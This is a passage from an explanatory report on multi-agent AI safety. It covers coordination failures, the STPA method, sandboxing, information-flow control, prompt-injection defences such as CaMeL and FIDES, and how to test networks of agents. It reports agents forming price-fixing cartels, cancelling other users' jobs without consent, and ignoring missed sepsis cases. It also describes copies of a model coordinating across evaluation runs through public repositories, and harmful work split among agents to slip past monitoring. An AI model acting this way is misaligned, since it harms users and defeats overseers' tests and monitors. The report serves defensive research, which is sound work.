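Deference to authority had the clearest effect. Five agents worked in sequence on a patient's treatment plan. The second proposed the plan that medical guidelines supported, and the third, playing a senior doctor, proposed a wrong one. When the last two agents were told nothing about the third agent's standing, the final plan was correct in all ten runs. When their instructions described that agent as highly experienced, the final plan was wrong in all ten, even though the instructions added that authorities can make mistakes. Chance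 can't plausibly explain the difference, but the researchers used the same clinical information throughout, so the result may not hold for other cases or wordings.

In the accounts office, a harmless-looking description could disable a check. If someone told the checking agent that the reading agent was very reliable, the checking agent might stop questioning doubtful records.

### Copies that make the same choice

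Agents built on the same model often make the same choice when people would make different ones. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work together on a game gave their separate versions of the code the same name. In another, agents could build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents working on similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

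Like common-cause failure, similarity between agents makes copies less useful as backups for one another. It can also cause harm when no agent has made a mistake that a test would catch, because a choice that is reasonable for one agent can be disastrous when hundreds make it at once. Anthropic gave agents jobs to run on a system with limited capacity, and the agents had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

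The accounts office could have the same problem at the end of a month. One supplier's agent asking about a late payment every minute is a nuisance, but 400 such agents could keep the company's agents too busy to make any payments. An analyst using a conventional threat model would list this as denial of service and look for someone responsible, but nobody would have intended it.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and developers. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

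### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) measured miscoordination directly. It compared a single agent serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The users had different goals and competed for a limited resource, but sensible compromises were available. The study used 77 scenarios in four environments, and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

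In the first environment, researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing. In the second, programmers shared a queue for merging code before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so each booking meant moving a routine patient to another time. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. Agents in these teams could send each other messages.

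| Environment | What the researchers measured | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue | Value of merged code, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

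In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged group meals or trips. One user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

The causes differed. With the computing budget, larger teams did less, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94–99% of completed runs, but often too late, and it could see the message when it ordered in only 47–67%. In the clinic, the agents often had the necessary information but offered a later day, a waiting list or another alternative. Opus 5 clinic teams that couldn't exchange messages did better than those that could, 81.0% against 69.5%, probably in part because all the agents could read shared patient notes.

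Paliskara and colleagues found a different fix for each problem:

- For the computing budget, they added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. These teams outperformed the single agent with four or eight users, but not with 16.
- In the merge queue, they told the agents which changes mattered most and which one to drop. Both models then achieved 97% of the best possible value, though with only five runs per scenario.
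- In the clinic, they told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and complete the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's results.
- For group bookings, software blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. This rescued 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of failed Sonnet 5 runs. Simply running them again rescued 45.5% and 30.3%.

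A fix that worked in one environment could fail in another. Letting only a lead agent place the group order was about as effective as rerunning the task.

The single agent has an important advantage in the comparison because it can see every user's request. Competing companies would rarely agree to share an agent on those terms, so part of the gap comes from keeping their information and interests separate. The fixes require someone with the power to appoint a lead or change the shared software. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that nobody may have that power in a system that formed without central planning.

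A group's average result can also hide harm to its members. In the computing-budget environment, agents running on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually scored higher, so an operator who looked only at the total value of finished work would have missed the problem, or even rewarded it.

The researchers are releasing 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench. Running all 74 once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, and few academic groups will be able to afford many repetitions.

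### Will better models solve this?

A sceptic could reasonably object that the laboratory setup caused these failures. Anthropic's researchers gave agents incompatible tasks and the power to lock each other out, and real companies would try to avoid both. The newest models also did much better. Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and was far better than the other models at pooling private facts. If this trend continues, some emergent failures may disappear even if companies don't change how they build systems.

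The first part of the objection is a good reason not to use these percentages as forecasts. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports a similar concern among researchers who want to study agents over long periods in rich, realistic settings. But coordination problems don't depend on an extreme set-up. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes research where two models working together on programming tasks did worse than one alone. Paliskara and colleagues used ordinary errands, and point out that groups of agents have already caused serious harm outside the laboratory, including by taking over a public wiki. Such incidents show that group failures can happen in practice, but are little evidence of how often they do.

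The improvement in newer models doesn't extend to every group failure. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing teams with single agents on 12 tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then examined whether more capable models would close the gap in alignment. Its agents all worked towards a shared goal, with no attacker and no conflicting instructions.

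In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

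Srinivasan and colleagues gave this task to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight programmers. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. The researchers found no clear trend with capability, so a company can't assume that a more capable model will make a team safer.

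They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each programmer worked on one module, so agents were less likely to test the whole program. When they did notice that the program was missing sick patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's job. Users often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that meant nobody looked after the patients.

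This study also used an artificial task, and all five models came from one developer. The researchers treated a single agent's choice as the standard, though a hospital might balance cost and safety differently. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on good individual behaviour, because the same model made very different choices alone and in a team, and testing it alone would have shown only the safer choice.

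Group chat and peer review didn't reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and give a lead agent the authority to change any part of the program, which made one agent responsible for the interactions.

### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers already have a method for analysing harm that arises without an attacker. Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a system's failure to enforce limits on what its parts do and how they interact. Broken parts can lead to an accident, but one can also happen when every part works as specified.

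Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the probable cause was a brief signal from sensors in its legs as the legs unfolded. The landing software treated the signal as contact with the ground and shut down the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The sensors were known to produce such signals, and the software met its written requirements, but the engineers had failed to control how the two worked together.

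System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems in advance. An analyst can apply its four steps to the company's double payment.

The analyst first identifies the losses that matter and the conditions that could lead to them. Here, the loss is money the company paid but didn't owe, and the dangerous condition is a second payment for the same order. The analyst then draws a diagram of control, rather than data flow, to show who can give each command, what it affects and what feedback comes back. The diagram would show that the clerk and the checking agent can both approve a bill for the same order, and that neither automatically learns what the other has done.

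The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA uses four prompts, applied here to the command "approve this bill".

| How a command can be unsafe | In the accounts office |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A genuine bill goes unpaid and the supplier stops deliveries |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | The checking agent approves the corrected copy after the clerk has approved the original |
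| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The checking agent approves a bill before the records show an earlier payment |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A standing approval for a monthly bill continues after the contract ends |

Finally, the analyst asks why a controller might give each unsafe command. In STPA, every controller acts on a picture of the process it controls, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. The checking agent treated the order as unpaid because it had received no information to the contrary. The fund's program in the flash crash had a similar weakness, since it used trading volume as its measure of how much it could sell and ignored the falling price.

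Based on this analysis, the company could update each order as soon as someone approves a bill for it, and let only one person or agent handle a disputed bill at a time. The gateway could also refuse any payment that would take the total for an order above the agreed amount, whatever the invoice number. None of these changes requires a more accurate checking agent, and the last would also stop a fraudster who tried to bill twice.

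STPA is more practical for large numbers of agents than a search through every pair, because it starts from a few losses and works back to the commands that could cause them. It still depends on the analyst drawing the right diagram of the control structure, which may change during the day if agents can create other agents or find new tools. It is also harder to determine what a language model "believes" about an order than to read a value from a conventional controller. STPA doesn't estimate how often an unsafe command will occur.

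The method also shows where the company's control ends. The company can instruct its own correspondence agent to cancel the original bill before asking for a corrected copy, but it can't instruct the supplier's agent. It can only decide which bills to accept and how to handle two bills for the same order.

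## Placing fixed limits around unreliable agents

The payment gateway enforces its cap on each order's total no matter how often the checking agent makes mistakes. Designers can protect the whole system the same way, by assuming that any agent may fail and using ordinary software to limit the effects of a failure.

A fixed limit lets the company work out its maximum loss without knowing any agent's failure rate, whereas a monitor such as ProbGuard only estimates how likely a breach is. Suppose the gateway caps payments at €50,000 a day and staff check the bank statement every two days. An attacker who controlled every agent could take at most €100,000 before someone noticed. This calculation relies on the gateway working every time, so the company keeps the gateway small and free of language models, which would make the trusted computing base probabilistic.

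Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

### Least privilege for agents

Many agents can use every tool connected to them, even those the task doesn't require. Christodorescu and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation tells users to enable only the connectors they need for the current task. This relies on users to enforce least privilege, though they may know little about security. The accounts office can have software enforce the limits instead, because each of its agents has a narrow job.

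| Agent | What the software allows | What a compromised agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Open suppliers' emails; add records to the queue | Submit false records |
| Checking | Read orders and the supplier register; approve or reject bills | Approve bad bills from registered suppliers |
| Paying | Ask the gateway to pay approved bills | Delay payments |
| Correspondence | Email registered suppliers | Send suppliers false or misleading messages |

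Progent, a system for writing such rules, checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions and their conditions. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and plants injections in the data. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks agents completed when there was no attack fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, agents completed more tasks with Progent than without it (61.3% against 54.0%), presumably because blocking the attack let them continue the task.

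A cruder method is to have the model choose its tools before it reads any data, and to switch off the rest. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) tried this on AgentDojo in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, and the number of successful injections fell from 152 to 20. The method can't help much when the user and the attacker need the same tool. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool, which an attacker could use to steal money.

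An agent's limits also have to carry over to any work it hands to another agent. Otherwise the reading agent could get around its limits by asking a more powerful agent to make a payment. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that restricts delegated authority, but it reduces task completion by 8.6 percentage points when agents work interactively.

### Sandboxes and a team of 1,000 agents

The accounts office's reading agent opens attachments from strangers, any of which could contain a malicious program. The company can sandbox the agent in a virtual machine that holds no credentials, has no access to the rest of the network and starts afresh for each email. A mail server delivers one message to the machine, which can send out only a record with four fields. A malicious attachment that took over the entire machine could therefore do no worse than submit a false record.

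Anthropic used a similar design on a much larger scale in November 2026. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access. Its only connection to the outside was a gateway, which called the language model and passed requests to a shared code repository and a shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed every action afterwards.

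The separate machines also prevented resource shortages. On one shared machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out.

The results show that agents can do ambitious work within tight limits. An earlier project had taken dozens of agents 11 days, with a researcher directing them. The new team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long, although it started with a list of milestones and 47 lemmas proved in the earlier project.

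Anthropic calls this a toy experiment, and it is weak evidence about open networks. All the agents had one owner and one goal, and no stranger could send them text. They also didn't need internet access to do mathematics, whereas an accounts office has to receive email. Most importantly, the proof language Lean checks every step, so a careless or hostile helper couldn't get a false proof accepted. No program can check a plumber's bill for honesty in the same way. Anthropic had acknowledged three months earlier that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real-world settings with many other agents.

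The sandboxes also left the agents able to affect each other, because all 1,000 could write to the same database. If every agent read every note, each compromised agent would reach 999 others, and a compromise could spread even if each reader had only slightly more than a 0.1% chance of being compromised by it. The classifier might stop the harmful commands that followed, but it also makes mistakes.

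Sandboxes can also fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the closer monitoring and tighter restrictions on internet access that the company added after a containment lapse that year.

### Labels that travel with the data

Access rules determine whether an agent can read the purchase prices, but not what happens to the prices afterwards. Information-flow control limits what happens to them by labelling data according to its origin or sensitivity and enforcing rules about where labelled data may go.

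A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read something. In an example adapted from Costa and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Charlie may read one document and Bob, Charlie and Dana may read another, so only Bob and Charlie may read a text that combines the two. An integrity label instead lists the people who could have influenced a text, so the label on a combined text includes everyone on either list.

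Labels can prevent the price leak that the checking and correspondence agents could cause together, even if neither agent recognises it. The checking agent's explanation carries the same label as the prices the agent has read, and the email software blocks the explanation from being sent to anyone outside the company.

The same rule would also block most legitimate messages. When a conventional program adds two numbers, software can trace the total to those two numbers. Nobody can yet trace a language model's output to particular parts of its input with the same precision. Any word in the context might have affected any word the model writes, so the output has to carry every label in the context. Eventually all the data carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion.

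Suppose the checking agent has read the prices of 400 suppliers in one session, and each supplier may see only its own. Anything the agent then writes could depend on all the prices, so it can't even tell a supplier that its invoice has arrived. Integrity labels cause a similar problem. Once the agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including its approvals.

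Connections between agents make this worse. If each agent reads the output of five others and no sources overlap, a message can carry labels from five agents after one step, 25 after two and 625 after four.

The company could start a new context for each invoice, which keeps the suppliers' labels apart but discards whatever the agent has learned. Costa and colleagues describe a more selective method from earlier research. Software identifies the part of the input that affected an answer, then has the model answer again using only that part. The new answer is about as useful and carries fewer labels. The company could also keep the labelled text away from the model that makes the decisions.

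### Plans that ordinary software can check

In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. Before looking at the calendar, the model writes a plan to read today's entries and email them to the boss's address. Ordinary software then carries out both steps. Hostile text in the calendar can change what the email says, but it can't add a step or change the recipient.

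Many plans require a model to read untrusted text. Willison's "dual LLM" design gives this job to a quarantined model that has no tools. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees the text. The quarantined model's answers are stored in variables, which the privileged model can pass on without reading their contents.

CaMeL extends this idea by having the privileged model write a short computer program. A special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the company's rules. If an employee of the accounts office asked CaMeL to pay this morning's invoice, the program might contain four steps:

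1. The quarantined model copies the order number from the email.
2. The program looks up that order in the company's records.
3. It stops if the company has already paid for the order.
4. It pays the amount in the order to the account in the supplier register.

The interpreter can confirm that the amount and the account came from the company's own records. A forger could still supply a genuine order number, but the money would go to the genuine supplier, perhaps before the goods arrived.

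*CapLite* (2026) reports that, in a comparison on small language models, CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks but used 93,700 tokens per task, more than three times as many as an undefended agent. *AutoDojo* (2026) found CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but on four of five models it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks more than any other defence did.

The rules matter as much as the separation between the two models. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) repeated the CaMeL tests with the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. With the rules off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one of the models. Some injections also succeeded when a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program to carry out whatever the file requested, so the file's author controlled the agent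 without reaching the privileged model.

CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool's output will look like, because the model writes the program before it has seen any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, found that it performed poorly until the researchers added these descriptions. They consider this a modest, one-time job.

### FIDES and the cost of its rules

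FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose one step at a time. Each piece of data has a label. If a tool returns something less trustworthy than what the model has already seen, FIDES hides it in a variable. Before each tool call, software checks the labels against the rules. A rule might require that a message's recipient come from a trusted source but allow the message itself to include text from the web.

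Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. FIDES can then ask a quarantined model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, while a 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words can carry about 199. A rule can therefore accept the answer and still keep the message out. The sender of the text can influence the answer, but can't use it to deliver new instructions. (The tests described below didn't include this feature.)

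Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with a basic agent on AgentDojo. Without any rules, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent, but none succeeded against either agent with the rules on. The table shows how much worse both agents did on ordinary tasks with the rules on when they ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Tasks completed, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
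|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged across the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%. Adding only the rules to the basic agent reduced its completion rate to 42%, so hiding text in variables recovered some of the loss. Using a stronger model recovered more, with FIDES completing 68% of the tasks in the travel environment when it used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, because o1 was better at using the variables.

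Better models can't fix all the failures, because the rules were working as intended when they blocked many of the banking tasks. In those tasks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a payment. Reading the file made the context untrusted, and the rules don't allow payments from an untrusted context. The rules most hinder the kind of work the accounts office does. The right steps depended on what the agent read in 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

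The result of zero successful injections also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a company would have to label fields without knowing which ones attackers will use. It could mark all outside data as untrusted, but that would block more work. FIDES also relies on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy, and it doesn't prevent someone from inferring a little confidential information from which tools the agent uses and in what order.

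### Rules for web requests

CaMeL and FIDES work with tools whose meaning is clear, such as one that sends an email. A browser agent's clicks are hard to restrict directly. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from navigating straight to a website, but it searched for the site and clicked on the result.

The ceLLMate system checks the requests that the browser sends to websites. An order on Amazon reaches the company's servers as a particular kind of request, whichever button the agent clicks. Under the proposal, each website publishes an "agent sitemap" that lists the requests relevant to security and their meanings, such as "view cart" or "place order". The website's developers or another trusted party also write standard rules. When a user gives the agent a task, a language model selects the rules the task needs and fills in details such as a maximum price.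 The user confirms the rules, and a browser extension enforces them.

If the paying agent used the bank's website, the extension could allow transfers up to €10,000 and block attempts to add a payee. But the bank would first have to publish a sitemap. Meng and colleagues had to make their own 51-entry sitemap for GitLab.

The ceLLMate paper tests the system on two GitLab tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting one, and against 12 attacks, including deleting projects and stealing access tokens. Scripts carried out each attack directly, as if the attacker had complete control of the agent, and ceLLMate blocked all 12. This is stronger evidence than 12 failed prompt injections would be, because it doesn't depend on how well any model resists. But all the attacks required actions that the rules prohibited, so the test shows only that ceLLMate enforces its rules.

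The extension slowed page loading by 7.25% with 100 sitemap entries and by 15% with 300. Most users wouldn't notice, because the agent spends more time waiting for its language model. Meng and colleagues did not measure how many tasks a protected agent can complete, as they considered existing benchmarks too limited.

ceLLMate assumes that the sitemap is complete and that no other browser extension interferes. If a website's developers leave an action out of the sitemap, the user has no more protection than before. ceLLMate also doesn't cover WebSockets, the open connections that many sites use for live updates, and it doesn't track whether untrusted text led to a request.

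### Outside enforcement or better training?

Supporters of fixed limits argue that only software outside the model can provide a guarantee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while both they and their defences depend on today's language models. They point out that more than a decade of research has not solved the similar problem of altered pictures that fool image-recognition systems.

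*AutoDojo* provides some support for this view. Its automated attacker, which adapts to each defence, was generally more effective against systems that use a model to make some of their decisions. DRIFT, for example, uses a model to check whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. If CaMeL's rules are correct, rewording an injection doesn't help the attacker, because CaMeL tracks where the text came from, regardless of how persuasive it is.

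Others put more faith in training, for two good reasons. First, trained resistance is improving. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive injections succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Second, trained resistance works on any website or document, without needing a label or sitemap.

Strict limits may remove much of an agent's usefulness. For example, an agent asked to complete everything on today's to-do list has to read the list before it can plan. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most can't support tasks like this and that 33 require extra computation.

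Training has made attacks harder, but a company can't treat 0.41% as an upper limit on an attacker's success rate, because the stronger version of Shade succeeded in most of its attempts on Fable 5.

It is also unclear how much fixed limits must reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes RANDORI, a newer system that achieved near-perfect security in its developers' tests while completing as many tasks as an undefended agent. Outside researchers may find weaknesses in it, but some future designs can probably avoid the losses shown in the FIDES table.

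The choice between Progent and CaMeL depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. In the *CapLite* comparison, agents under attack completed 40.6% of their tasks with Progent and about 29% with CaMeL, but Progent let through 676 attacks and CaMeL only 20. If both sets of figures cover the same 13,935 attempts, agents using Progent complete about 2.5 more tasks for each additional successful attack. That might be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters, but not for one that pays bills.

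A company can use both methods. The accounts office can state exactly which bank accounts it may pay, so software should enforce that rule. It can't write an exact rule for whether an emergency plumber's bill is reasonable, so a better-trained model would help with that decision. Christodorescu and colleagues likewise recommend layering access rules with defences inside the model.

### Harm that breaks no rule

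Fixed limits can't prevent an agent from misusing a power it legitimately has. If ceLLMate allows an agent to comment on a GitLab issue, it doesn't check the comment's text. Meng and colleagues left the benchmark's Reddit attacks out of their test because most of them involved phishing or harassment through ordinary comments. The accounts office's correspondence agent could tell every supplier that the company was about to go bankrupt, using only its permission to send email.

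An agent can also make a poor decision without breaking the rules. One FIDES test asked an agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent looked at the amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. The rules allowed this because the agent had seen only trusted data.

The hardest case for information-flow control arises when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a document that an attacker has altered. The agent does what the user asked, so the software has no departure from the plan to detect. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL, FIDES and two other systems leave essentially the same few cases unsolved, including this one, and interprets them as a limit of the whole approach. In the accounts office, the same problem could arise with any bill that has no purchase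 order.

Actions that are each permitted can also add up to something harmful. In an example from Meng and colleagues, an agent that may check out a shopping cart worth less than $50 could buy two carts at $49 each. They solve this by counting the purchases and allowing only one. The accounts office needs a similar count to stop the paying agent from splitting a €15,000 bill into two payments.

A spending limit has to cover all the agents together. If the company ran ten paying agents and gave each a daily limit of €50,000, they could spend €500,000 a day between them. A single gateway can keep a combined total for agents with the same owner. But there is no combined total across different owners, so a fraudster could bill a hundred companies €900 each, and each company would see only one small payment.

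The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes GTG-1002, a case in which attackers divided harmful work among several agents and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it. A rule that examines one action at a time can also miss harm divided this way, however reliably software enforces the rule.

Finally, somebody has to choose the rules. A general assistant needs different rules for each request, so a language model usually has to select or write them. In ceLLMate's tests, three models from 2025 chose rules for 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks. The best model made two mistakes and the worst made eight. In one, the user wanted to add a sofa to a wishlist, but the model selected a rule for adding items to the shopping cart.

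Details were harder for the models to get right. On the 32 shopping tasks that needed a value such as a spending limit, both the rules and the values were correct in 81% to 97% of cases. If a model sets the limit at $500 when the user meant $50, the extension will enforce the $500 limit.

An attacker can't easily cause these mistakes, because the model sees only the user's request and the available rules. The user can also correct them before the agent starts. But Costa and colleagues warn that people grow tired of confirmation requests, and a user who approves dozens of them a day may not notice an extra zero.

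## Testing a network of agents

Fixed limits still allow agents to do some kinds of harm, so the company also has to test how its agents behave within those limits. Suppose the accounts office builds a copy of its whole system, with simulated suppliers and a simulated bank, and runs it through a month's work. No wrongful payments go out. This is encouraging, but another run with the same invoices could produce a different result.

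### One run is one observation

Suppose the team repeats the simulated month ten times, and in two of the runs the office pays a bill twice. The best estimate of the monthly chance of a double payment is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The interval would narrow to 13–29% if 20 of 100 runs had a double payment, and to 18–23% if 200 of 1,000 did.

Published network tests often have few runs. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) ran each experiment in *Magentic Marketplace* five times. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in simulated businesses, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in ten. With the same proportions in 24 runs per model, the chance would be less than one in 100.

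These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but agents can pass information between runs. The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that copies of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created. Ten runs that share information this way may provide little more evidence than one. Testers therefore have to give each run fresh accounts and storage, and block any outside service where one run could leave something for another.

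### Why replay fails

A simulation usually makes its random choices with a number generator that starts from a "seed", and the same seed always produces the same choices. The team can record the seed that sets the order in which invoices arrive and agents act, along with each agent's model version, instructions, tools and initial memory. If the company also runs the models itself and uses the deterministic calculations that Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated, it can replay a simulated month exactly.

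An exact replay helps the team find out why a run went wrong, but not whether a fix works. Suppose the team rewrites the checking agent's instructions and replays a month that ended in a double payment. On the third day, the new checking agent asks a supplier a different question. The recording contains only the answer to the old question, so the supplier's agent has to write a new one, which changes what the correspondence agent reads. By the end of the month, the replay has become a new run. If it contains no double payment, the fix may have worked, or the run may be one of the eight in ten that would have gone well anyway.

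The team therefore has to run the old and new versions many times and compare the results. It needs about 200 runs of each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10%.

Another option is to replace the other agents with fixed scripts. Anthropic did this to test whether models notice a dishonest colleague. One agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a set rate, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so an attentive agent could catch the contradictions. As that rate increased, the accuracy of route choices fell to about 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The comparison between models was fair because the scouts did not adapt to what the agent said. But a scripted liar can't change its story when someone becomes suspicious, as a real one would.

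Tests on a live network are hard to repeat because the agents can change. Some agents on Microsoft Research's internal platform became harder to attack during the study, so a second trial would have started under different conditions. A company can save a snapshot of its own agents' memories and restore it before each trial, but it can't do this for its suppliers' agents.

### A thousand agents with one history

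Testing one agent 1,000 times is not enough to predict how 1,000 agents will behave together, because agents in a network read the same documents, react to the same events and influence each other.

Suppose 1,000 companies use payment agents that rely on a shared directory of bank accounts. In one month out of ten, a wrong account gets into the directory and 900 agents send money to it. In the other nine months, no agent makes a mistake. The average failure rate is 9% per agent per month, but a one-month run would show either 0% or 90%. If the agents instead failed independently at the same average rate, nearly every run would have between 70 and 110 failures. An insurer could plan for these independent failures much more easily than for occasional months with 900 failures.

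A thousand runs of one agent wouldn't reveal the problem either. The testers would have to supply the directory, and if they supplied a correct one, the agent would pass every time.

Under the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges, if the average correlation between agents' failures is 0.1, then 1,000 agents in one run provide roughly as much information as ten independent agents. For questions about the whole network, such as whether a false claim takes over, each run counts as one observation. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten runs without a network-wide failure leave an upper bound of about 26% on the chance of one, even though 10,000 agents took part.

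### Three places to test

Researchers can study a network in a simulation, on a live platform inside a company, or after release to the public.

| Setting | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated environment | Limited, because researchers invent the users, goods and past events | Mostly computing | High, because every run can start from the same state |
| Live internal platform | Higher, because agents act for real people and have long memories | Computing, staff time and possible harm to colleagues | Low, because each test changes the agents |
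| Observation of deployed systems | Highest | Little to set up, but failures have real victims | None, because events happen only once |

A sensible order is to look for failures on live systems first, then reproduce and measure them in a simulation. Simulations alone tend to include only the failures their designers thought of, and testers can't separate the causes of a failure just by observing a live system.

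### Microsoft's simulated market

Magentic Marketplace is an open-source simulation in which assistant agents shop on behalf of customers and service agents represent businesses. Both connect to a central server. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them and pay for an order, and a service agent can reply and propose an order with a price. The researchers invented all the customers and businesses. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in the other. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

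Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An order missing even one of these is worth nothing. A complete order is worth twice the items' average price, and the customer's benefit is that value minus the price paid. The researchers can therefore score each run and compare it with the best possible outcome.

Bansal and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation by having some businesses put misleading material in their descriptions. Three tactics were familiar from advertising aimed at people: false credentials, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. Two others were prompt injections of different strength.

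The weaker models were easy to manipulate. Injections often diverted all payments to the dishonest business when the assistants ran on GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B, and false credentials and invented popularity also worked on the last two. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted manipulation, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini. All five tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time.

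Sonnet 4.5 still made poor choices when nobody tried to manipulate it. In a test of whether assistants favour the first offer, it accepted that offer every time under some conditions. Every model tested had this bias, choosing the first offer in 60–100% of cases, which gave the business that responded first an estimated 10- to 30-fold advantage. Testing only for attacks would have given Sonnet 4.5 an almost perfect score and missed this bias, which rewards businesses for speed over quality.

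### Near-immunity in a market, trouble in a network

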